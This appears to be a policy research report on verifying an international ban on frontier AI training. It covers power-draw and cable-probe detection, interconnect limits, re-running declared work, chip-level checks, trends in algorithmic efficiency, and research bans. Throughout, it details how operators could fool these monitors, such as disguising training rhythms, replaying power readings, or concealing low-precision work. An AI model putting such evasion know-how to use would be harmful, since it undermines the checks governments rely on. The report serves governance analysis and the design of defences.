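A data centre can use the same chips to train an AI model and to run one for customers on the same day. If a ban lets existing AI services continue, inspectors therefore have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training, even in data centres whose owners have declared every chip. They can't yet do this reliably when a government is trying to deceive them. Most of the equipment they would need is still in laboratory trials or has not been built.

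| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present, how they are connected, whether they are on | Entry to the building | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about forbidden work | Contact with staff | Yes |
| Power measurement | Whether the work resembles training, or differs from what the operator declared | A meter on the building's supply or a sensor on each chip's cables | Small trials and simulations |
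| Limits on communication | That servers can't exchange enough data for ordinary large-scale training | Control of the network equipment | Small trials |
| Re-running declared work | That declared jobs really ran and account for the chips' time | Models, code and data, plus computers both sides trust | No |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which programs each chip ran | Secure new chips or secure additions to old ones | Only basic security features |

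### Inspectors, cameras and staff

As soon as an agreement let them in, inspectors could count the chips, check the cabling and install cameras to make sure that nothing leaves. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already monitor many private commercial sites continuously. But a rack of servers looks the same whether it is training a model or serving one, so inspectors could see what the site is capable of but learn very little about its current use.

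The engineers at a data centre know what it is doing, and inspectors could question them as they would in a search for hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, lists staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology.

### Measuring electricity

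In each step of training, the chips calculate how the model should change, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this in unison, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips running inference don't share a rhythm like this, because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

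Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this pulse. The meter read the building's power supply at least twice a second and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It gave false alarms 1% of the time, which would mean about three a day at every site. A stricter test that combined a day's readings gave about one false alarm per site every thousand days, or roughly one a day across all the world's data centres above 10 megawatts.

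An operator can make the rhythm irregular. The best disguise in the simulation hid 73% of five-minute samples, but the day-long test still caught 87% of those runs. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for an equally good model. A violator with plenty of spare chips might use it anyway.

The power data all came from a model of a data centre, because owners don't share real measurements. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also flatten the pulse in power use, and operators may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. A site permitted to do small training runs would also produce a pulse, which is a problem for a treaty that bans training only above a threshold.

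In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector built using only the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

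A probe is useful even though the chip has its own power readings, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could replay an old recording while the chip did something else.

Inspectors can record the work the operator has declared and investigate anything different, instead of teaching a detector what training looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on one chip with a small model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

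The monitor could miss hidden training when the original recording also contained some training, so inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and test the monitor regularly. An alarm means only that the data centre ran undeclared work, which might be a weather simulation that somebody forgot to list. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and nobody has tested whether inspectors could record them all.

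### Can an electricity bill limit hidden work?

Since every calculation uses energy, inspectors might hope to bound the hidden computing at a site from its total electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could conceal:

largest hidden work = (uncertainty about energy for declared work + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

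Estimates of what a data centre is computing based on its energy use have large uncertainties. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the same kind of calculation used about twice as much energy with some data as with others. An operator could declare work that uses a lot of energy, run a version that uses less, and use the remaining energy for hidden work. That work would also have to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

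In the worst case, inspectors could not use the electricity record to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is an upper bound, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

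The bound would fall to 34% if inspectors could re-run the declared work, measure its energy use themselves and determine the chip's clock speed. No available method can determine the clock speed if the operator is cheating. If the 34% bound applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, hidden work could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days but would need more than nine years to reach 10^27. Electricity totals are therefore almost useless for enforcing a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's, though they have some use under a much higher one.

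### Limiting communication

Copies of a model have to exchange updates during training, but not when they answer questions. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by allowing chips to communicate quickly within small groups but only slowly with the rest of the building.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, proposed limiting traffic between servers to one megabyte per second and tested the idea on four chips in two servers. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second sent by text inference. Image generation came close to the limit but did not exceed it. For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, one exchange of training updates involves about 1.3 terabytes, which would take more than two weeks at the proposed limit.

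They also tried DiLoCo, the method that lets groups of chips exchange updates less often. It cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but the remaining bursts were still far above the limit. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to exempt or supervise it.

The trial's monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to spoof. A serious monitoring system would need hardware that the operator can't alter. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such a system with minor changes to existing technology, and suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips.

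Such a limit does not prevent training within a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months without sending any data to the rest of the building, but would need about 600 years to reach 10^27. A treaty with a low ceiling would need smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest permitted models efficiently. The MIRI draft also allows limits on the chips' speed and number formats.

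A more intrusive approach is to record what the servers exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would give all data entering or leaving a site a time stamp and a short code derived from its contents. If inspectors later asked about a given hour, the operator would have to produce declared work that matched the codes. The proposal is a schematic design, but engineers elsewhere have built prototypes of simpler network taps.

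### Re-running samples of the work

Checking a developer's records by repeating part of the work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors pick some of the jobs and rerun parts of them on computers they trust. If the results match, they subtract the chip-hours that the declared work required from the chip-hours available. Any hours left over could have been used for forbidden work.

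Checking the work itself can establish much more than a power meter can, but at a large site inspectors' accounts of that work have to be extremely accurate. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes almost 10% of a month's capacity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of it. At a site with a million H100s, the same run takes 0.1%, so they would have to account for 99.9%, or more if the violator spread the run over several months. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 8% of the larger site's capacity for a year, and inspectors might find a gap that size with ordinary bookkeeping.

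The same program can also give slightly different results when it is run again on AI chips, so inspectors have to allow small differences without leaving enough room to cheat. The repeat run also requires the original models, code and data. Hardly any company or government would give these to a rival, so the work would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust, and no such data centre exists yet.

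### Building the checks into the chips

A chip could keep a tamper-proof record of the programs it ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. Some of the security features it would use are already common in AI chips. But they were designed to protect customers' data from thieves, and may not withstand a government with physical access to the chip and years to attack it.

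An older chip could get a separate secure processor that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can contact. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that on-chip checks need tamper-resistant monitoring that did not yet exist.

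China would also have to trust that security features designed in California contained no backdoor for American intelligence, and the United States would need the same assurance about Huawei's chips. Each side could examine the other's designs, but it would then have to confirm that the finished chips matched them.

### How long would it take to get ready?

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and distributed training that works almost as well as training at one site.

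Baker and colleagues expected operators to be able to get around both on-chip checks and external devices until researchers had made substantial progress. They gave no date, but they saw a plausible solution to every problem they identified. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their analysis does not cover a run just above the MIRI ceiling, which takes about 320 H100s for three months.

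The trials since then have made power measurement and communication limits look more practical than they did in 2025. But small research teams ran them on one to four chips or in simulation, well short of the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. If governments started that effort in 2027, they would finish in about 2032 by the five-year estimate.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

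Most of these methods work best on pre-training, in which a developer makes a new model from a huge amount of text. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve the model afterwards. During this stage the model mostly attempts practice problems, so most of the work is inference, which means running the model. A server generating practice solutions can have much the same traffic as one generating code for a customer.

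Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that communication limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer argues that such limits alone might hardly slow it, while much stricter checks might cause a delay of a year or more. None of the power trials included reinforcement learning, and their results may not carry over to it, because the model's attempts at tasks during training should also resemble inference in power readings.

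The limits would still obstruct pre-training a large new model across a whole data centre, but they would do much less to stop a developer from making an existing model more capable. The MIRI draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, an amount of computation that 96 H100s could perform in a month. To enforce that at a site with a million chips, inspectors would have to know which model was running and what happened to its answers. Re-running declared work could show them which model was running, if the method worked. Tracking the answers is harder, because an operator may have good reasons to keep them, and a customer could use them for training somewhere else.

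### Switching the chips off

If inspectors can't be sure what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off. Continual checks, by inspectors on site or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stay off. Confirming this is far easier than telling one kind of computing from another, because an inspector can disconnect the power supply, seal the switchgear, and leave a camera and a power meter in place.

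Applying it everywhere would be enormously expensive. Renting 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the world's stock at the end of 2025, for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $350 billion, nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested in 2025. This is only a rough guide to the annual loss, because rents would change and the stock has grown. It also leaves out losses to customers, who presumably value the services at more than they pay, and to investors and lenders who expected the data centres to earn money. Much of this computing power serves ordinary online businesses, so the damage would reach well beyond AI companies.

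A treaty could limit shutdowns by setting a high size threshold and leaving smaller sites alone, or by letting a site reopen once inspectors had fitted it with suitable equipment. Scher and colleagues think this would give countries a reason to join and cooperate, since they could keep using chips that inspectors can supervise. Owners losing billions of dollars a year to shutdowns would want better inspection equipment, but they would also press their governments to accept weak checks or leave the treaty.

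### Does better monitoring expose more secrets?

The access inspectors need to verify compliance can also help them spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The trade-off is especially severe for AI because anyone who copies a model's internal numbers has the model, and because armies and intelligence agencies may use the same data centres for secret work.

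Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a commentary on arms control and AI, argues that better AI analysis will make the trade-off worse. Software that is better at finding forbidden training in a set of measurements will also be better at extracting secrets from it. If governments respond by restricting what inspectors can measure, more doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. (The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over nuclear test inspections.)

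Some evidence supports his first step. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure and internal numbers. Their own probe takes ten million readings a second, while a meter on the whole building needs only two a second to detect a training rhythm and presumably reveals much less. But inspectors might store those readings for years, and nobody knows what software will be able to infer from them in 2035.

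Harack and colleagues propose a way to improve detection without disclosing as much to inspectors. Both sides would inspect and guard a data centre built for verification, and agree on every program it runs. An operator would send it encrypted records, models and data. The computers there would repeat samples of the work and release only a verdict, such as "matches the declaration" or "does not match". A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so even a thousand checks a day would reveal at most 125 bytes, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Better analysis would make the verdicts more accurate without showing inspectors any more of the operator's data.

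This is a good answer to Daley in principle, but both governments would have to trust all the hardware and code in the building, because one hidden flaw could expose their most valuable secrets. A verdict of "does not match" would also lead to an investigation, and the accuser would be unlikely to accept another one-word answer. So Daley's argument applies to most of the methods that inspectors could use soon, but it would be much weaker if somebody built a verification centre that both sides trusted. Until then, the most expensive check, confirming that a chip has no power, is also the one that exposes the fewest secrets, because it reveals nothing about what the chip's owner wanted to compute.

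## Will AGI go on needing large data centres?

The first AGI, if built with today's methods, will probably need a very large data centre. Later ones may not, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is a widely cited estimate, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today will take 10,000 in about two years. Sites smaller than that are already hard to find by satellite. A ban that limited only compute would therefore grow weaker every year unless it also slowed this research.

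### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given capability takes to train. If a new method lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often express the same thing as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer with 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as last year's can build what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP last year.

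The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because it also covers gains from better training data. These may account for most of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives only its author's view.

To estimate the rate, researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. They can then either pick one level of ability and fit a trend line to the models that reached it with the least compute, or fit an equation that links compute, date and ability across all the models. Data for both methods is scarce, because developers often keep their compute figures secret and the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right within a few years of its release.

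### Threefold a year or sixtyfold?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study based on the falling price of open models found about threefold.

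Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem of short-lived benchmarks by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, and see how much compute a given capability took at different times. The estimate that came out was about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. (Treating ability as one number is a simplification, as the researchers admit. Their equation underrated some Claude models at coding.)

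MIRI published much higher figures in December 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author drew a trend line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's own judgement of each line fell almost 60-fold a year.

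The individual lines range from a fall of about twofold a year to one of almost 30,000-fold. A critic blamed two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and some newer models "think" for longer before answering, which moves part of the compute from training to use. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

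The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage, and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. MIRI's figures include everything developers do after pre-training. They also include the advantages of coming second. A developer who follows another knows that the goal is reachable, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

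The equations also rest on doubtful assumptions, such as the usual one that all developers are equally skilled at any given moment. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, the estimate will be wrong, perhaps by enough that the true growth rate is nine times slower than estimated. Epoch AI's essay found published error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and it acknowledged that this answer might change from day to day.

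The catch-up rates are probably too high to apply to the first AGI, because its developer would have no leader to copy. They do apply to a violator of the ban who wants to match an existing model.

### How quickly would the cluster shrink?

Nobody knows how many chips an AGI would take. The table starts from 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than half the computing speed of the cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. It assumes that the violator trains for the same length of time each year and that efficiency improves at a constant rate, so that

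years to shrink tenfold = log(10) ÷ log(annual improvement)

| Annual improvement | From 100,000 to 10,000 | To 1,000 | To 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If the first AGI takes a million H100-equivalents, each row of the table is one step longer. If the hardware needed fell threefold a year, it would take about eight years, instead of six, to fit in a shipping container. If it fell 60-fold a year, it would take a little over two. The uncertainty about this rate matters more than the uncertainty about how much hardware the first AGI will need.

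If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a treaty's compute ceiling would have to fall just as fast to forbid the same models. In four years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 8 × 10^25 FLOP achieves now, so a ceiling left at 10^24 FLOP would allow models that now need about 80 times as much compute. Koopmanschap and Barten count this decline among the factors that determine how long today's enforcement methods will stay useful.

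For now, the largest runs are also growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the frontier can need ever larger sites even as matching last year's frontier takes smaller ones. A ban would end the growth in the largest runs, since nobody could legally run a larger cluster, but it would not automatically stop the decline in the size of site needed to reach a given capability.

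Faster chips further reduce the size of the data centre needed, because fewer of them can do the same work with less electricity. They don't change the figures in the table, which are in H100-equivalents, already a measure of speed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate ordinary hardware progress at about 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, that would cut the power a site needs from 100 megawatts to 10 in about 1.6 years instead of 2.1. If prices fell at the same rate, a capability that costs $700 million to train today would cost about $2 million in four years.

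An agreement could interrupt the hardware trend fairly easily, because so few companies make the chips. The MIRI draft would ban the design of more efficient chips. A violator who relied on chips hidden before the ban would benefit only from better methods, not from newer hardware.

### Would progress slow if nobody could train large models?

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving under a ban as it does now, but some evidence suggests it would not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the components of modern training methods on small models. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

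They then compared two designs at several sizes. The older LSTM processes text one word at a time, while the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The projected advantage of an early Transformer over the LSTM is about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

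One other change helped mainly at large scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, and correcting this brought another 3.7-fold gain. The remaining changes the researchers counted together brought a 2.6-fold gain. The total is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, well short of the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for the same period. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

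If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a ceiling on compute would slow progress in two ways. Part of what looks like steady invention has come from developers applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, which the ceiling would stop. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise the next good idea, which might look mediocre in a small test. People in the industry also report that some ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. At 2.1-fold a year, the cluster in the table would take about three years to shrink from 100,000 to 10,000, and the later steps might take longer, since the gains get smaller as the clusters do.

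But the Transformer is already public. A violator keeps its full benefit at whatever scale the hidden chips allow, and a ban could only hold back ideas nobody has had yet. The drafts' ceilings are also high compared with the compute used in this research. Even the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain, so a hidden site that could break the ceiling could also test ideas at quite a large scale.

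The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. They did not test better data, post-training or any method introduced after 2023. Epoch AI notes in its essay that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Developers can improve data without a very large training run, for instance by having an existing model write or filter it.

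### Research that needs only a few chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined how much compute researchers had used to develop the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher's summary in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), about half of the innovations had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s would do that much in less than four days. That is half the number the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unregistered, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

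This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Barnett counted innovations, and half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the gain. The ideas that took the fewest resources to develop could be the ones that save only 20% or 30% each. Still, small gains add up, and a patient group with an unregistered cluster could keep accumulating them.

AI systems may make secret research harder to detect by doing it themselves. AI companies are working to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, although people remain important. Until now, a secret research programme has needed both chips and rare human talent, and inspectors could look for either. Scher argues that once models can do the work, only the chips will be needed. The programme would then have no researchers who need salaries or might tell friends about it.

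Automated research could also compound, with better AI finding better methods, which produce better AI. Whether this process would speed up or peter out depends roughly on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the software. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If good ideas need large tests, a shortage of chips would hold back even a million AI researchers. A compute ceiling would probably slow the fall in the computing power needed for AGI, since some gains depend on large runs, but it is hard to see why a ceiling would stop that fall.

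### Could AGI need hardly any hardware?

The argument so far depends on AGI coming from something like today's language models. A different approach might need far less compute from the start. The human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, runs on about 20 watts.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. That is the speed of a single H100. A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to learn most of what an expert knows. At that speed, the whole education would take about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

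In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models lack something the brain has. He expects AGI to come from a future approach that is closer to how the brain learns and would reach human level and beyond with far less compute than companies now use. A small group might then build it without needing anything that inspectors could see from outside.

Scher and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AGI could be developed without large data centres. They observe that current AI needs much more data than humans do to learn the same things, which suggests that much better learning methods exist. They also concede that their proposed agreement would fail if it relied only on limiting chips and a low-compute approach succeeded.

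One good objection is that Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much computing might be enough for somebody who already had the software, and nobody has it. Another is that a baby does not start from nothing, because its brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Byrnes's side can answer that whatever evolution found has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. But this limits only the length of the design, and a short design can still be very hard to find. Researchers might need a great many experiments, some of them large.

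The figure is also uncertain. Carlsmith gave a less than 10%, but not zero, chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. At that speed, 30 years of learning would come to 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the size of Grok-3's training run.

Deep learning on large clusters has beaten brain-inspired approaches at almost everything commercially useful, even though those approaches have had decades of work and many clever supporters. This makes a sudden success unlikely in any given year. But a treaty meant to last for decades would face that risk every year, and limits on compute might push talented people towards this kind of research. Inspectors could see a slow decline in the compute needed by following published models, but they might not learn of a new approach until it worked.

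### A finished model is a different problem

Everything above concerns making an AGI, but running one takes much less hardware. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would have taken about 12,000 H100s three months to train. Stored at one byte per parameter, it fills 405 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of six H100s. Anyone could run it on a cluster well under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s.

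Copying a trained model is easier still. Its weights, the internal numbers that training produces, are an ordinary computer file that can be sent over a gigabit internet connection in under an hour. A thief or a disgruntled employee could take a copy without needing a data centre, and Scher does not expect the companies' security to hold against a determined government.

A ban based on training compute therefore has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. If an AGI already existed, governments would have to control what people do with chips they already own, down to very small clusters, and Scher and colleagues accept that this would be far more invasive. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Their draft does not try to stop people from using these models and forbids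 only large-scale further training.

In August 2025, before any of the 2026 models were released, they judged that it did not seem obvious that just running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also warned that the longer development continued, the harder monitoring would become, and that it might become impossible.

Developers have also learned to get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. According to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, these reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, although each answer takes more compute. A treaty that limits training but permits inference would still let developers improve performance this way.

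If an AGI were stolen, the number of chips the thief had would limit how many copies they could run. Six H100s could run one copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1, while a site with a million could run more than 160,000. A thief with a small cluster would have a capable assistant, but not the equivalent of a workforce that a government could run on a large cluster. Limits on hidden clusters would therefore reduce the damage a stolen AGI could do, unless a few copies were enough to design a better successor or spread to other people's machines.

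### Banning the research

One way to keep better methods from undermining a limit on compute is to stop research into them. The MIRI draft does this, and Scher and colleagues call it controversial, normally a bad idea, and unfortunately necessary. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady annual fall in the compute needed. By the estimate they use, the Transformer alone cut that compute 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at once.

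The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they significantly raise its abilities or sharply cut the compute it needs;
- methods of training across scattered sites that would help people avoid supervision;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Some of this research would be banned outright, and some could continue under supervision. An international office would decide what falls into each category and could revise the categories. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

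How many people this affects depends on how widely officials draw the circle. The draft gives rough numbers.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

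Governments could realistically track the first two groups, and perhaps part of the third. Supervising chip companies is easier than supervising their individual employees, because a few engineers cannot build a modern chip factory in secret. The last group is far too large to watch, and a new idea could come from it, though most of its members could not advance frontier AI on their own.

### Which checks would work?

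Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, or at least to make violations less likely. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for supervising declared organisations such as OpenAI, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. These look the most useful:

| Mechanism | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, from the people in them | Few people may know |
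| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, chip rentals and messages that point to a project | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Automated review of code | Forbidden work at declared organisations | Inspectors must know that they see all the code |
| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | Models doing forbidden research | Users can disguise requests; covers only known chips |
| Review of training code on declared clusters | New methods that someone developed in secret | Does not cover secret clusters |

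Intelligence agencies already do the work listed in the second row, and financial rewards seem to help whistleblowers come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Reviewing training code can help reveal secret research. A small hidden group that discovered a much better method would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and nearly all the large clusters would be under supervision. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared training run, they would know that somebody had been doing forbidden research. The check works less well in the case that matters most, where the method is so efficient that the group's own chips are enough.

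Other mechanisms on the list are weaker. Companies could have several employees sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, which is easy to arrange but would do little to stop a competent cheat. Employees could also take polygraph tests, as the CIA requires of its staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Inspectors could let chips run only approved models, but the closest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which people often got around.

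### Objections to a research ban

The draft would make it a crime to publish or teach certain ideas, and a free society needs a very good reason to do that. There is some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The best chance of a ruling came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it then dropped the case.

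AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design. A hospital researcher who finds a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the compute may have found a method that lets other models be trained with less compute too. Scher accepts that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Officials would also have to describe the banned research clearly enough for honest people to avoid it, and that description would help anyone willing to break the ban find it.

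The checks could also do harm. Software that monitors researchers' computers, reads their plans and reviews their papers before publication would make it easier for a government to silence them for other reasons. Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks, and thinks some of the mechanisms might be undesirable. Rewards for whistleblowers carry little of this danger compared with secure offices where researchers may not bring their own phones.

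The ban could be hard to enforce against research, because a useful idea may be a few lines of code and the experiments behind it may need only a handful of chips. The United States classed cryptographic techniques as defence articles until 1996, partly to limit their spread, but strong encryption is now standard on phones. A state that wanted to break the ban could put fifty good researchers on a military base and forbid them to publish.

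A ban can be useful even if it doesn't catch everybody. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and the chance to publish, and investors do not put billions into illegal research. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 10% effort would stretch the 2.1 years in the table to 21, and the first step would take almost six years even at the 60-fold rate. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on might be among the best and AI could replace some of those who stopped.

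A research ban is therefore more convincing against companies and universities, where most of the published progress comes from, than against a secret state project. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. The ban is meant to spare inspectors from finding ever smaller clusters, but to check it thoroughly they would have to find clusters of eight chips or the people using them.

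## How does controlling compute compare with controlling nuclear material?

In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Advocates of an AGI ban often cite this record because governments achieved it partly by tracking two scarce materials, and the advocates hope governments can do the same with chips. The comparison is strong for new chips and very large data centres, but much weaker for small clusters, where inspectors would lack most of the advantages that nuclear inspectors have.

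### Why inspectors count material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, but bomb makers want about 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a separate chemical plant has to extract it from the used fuel.

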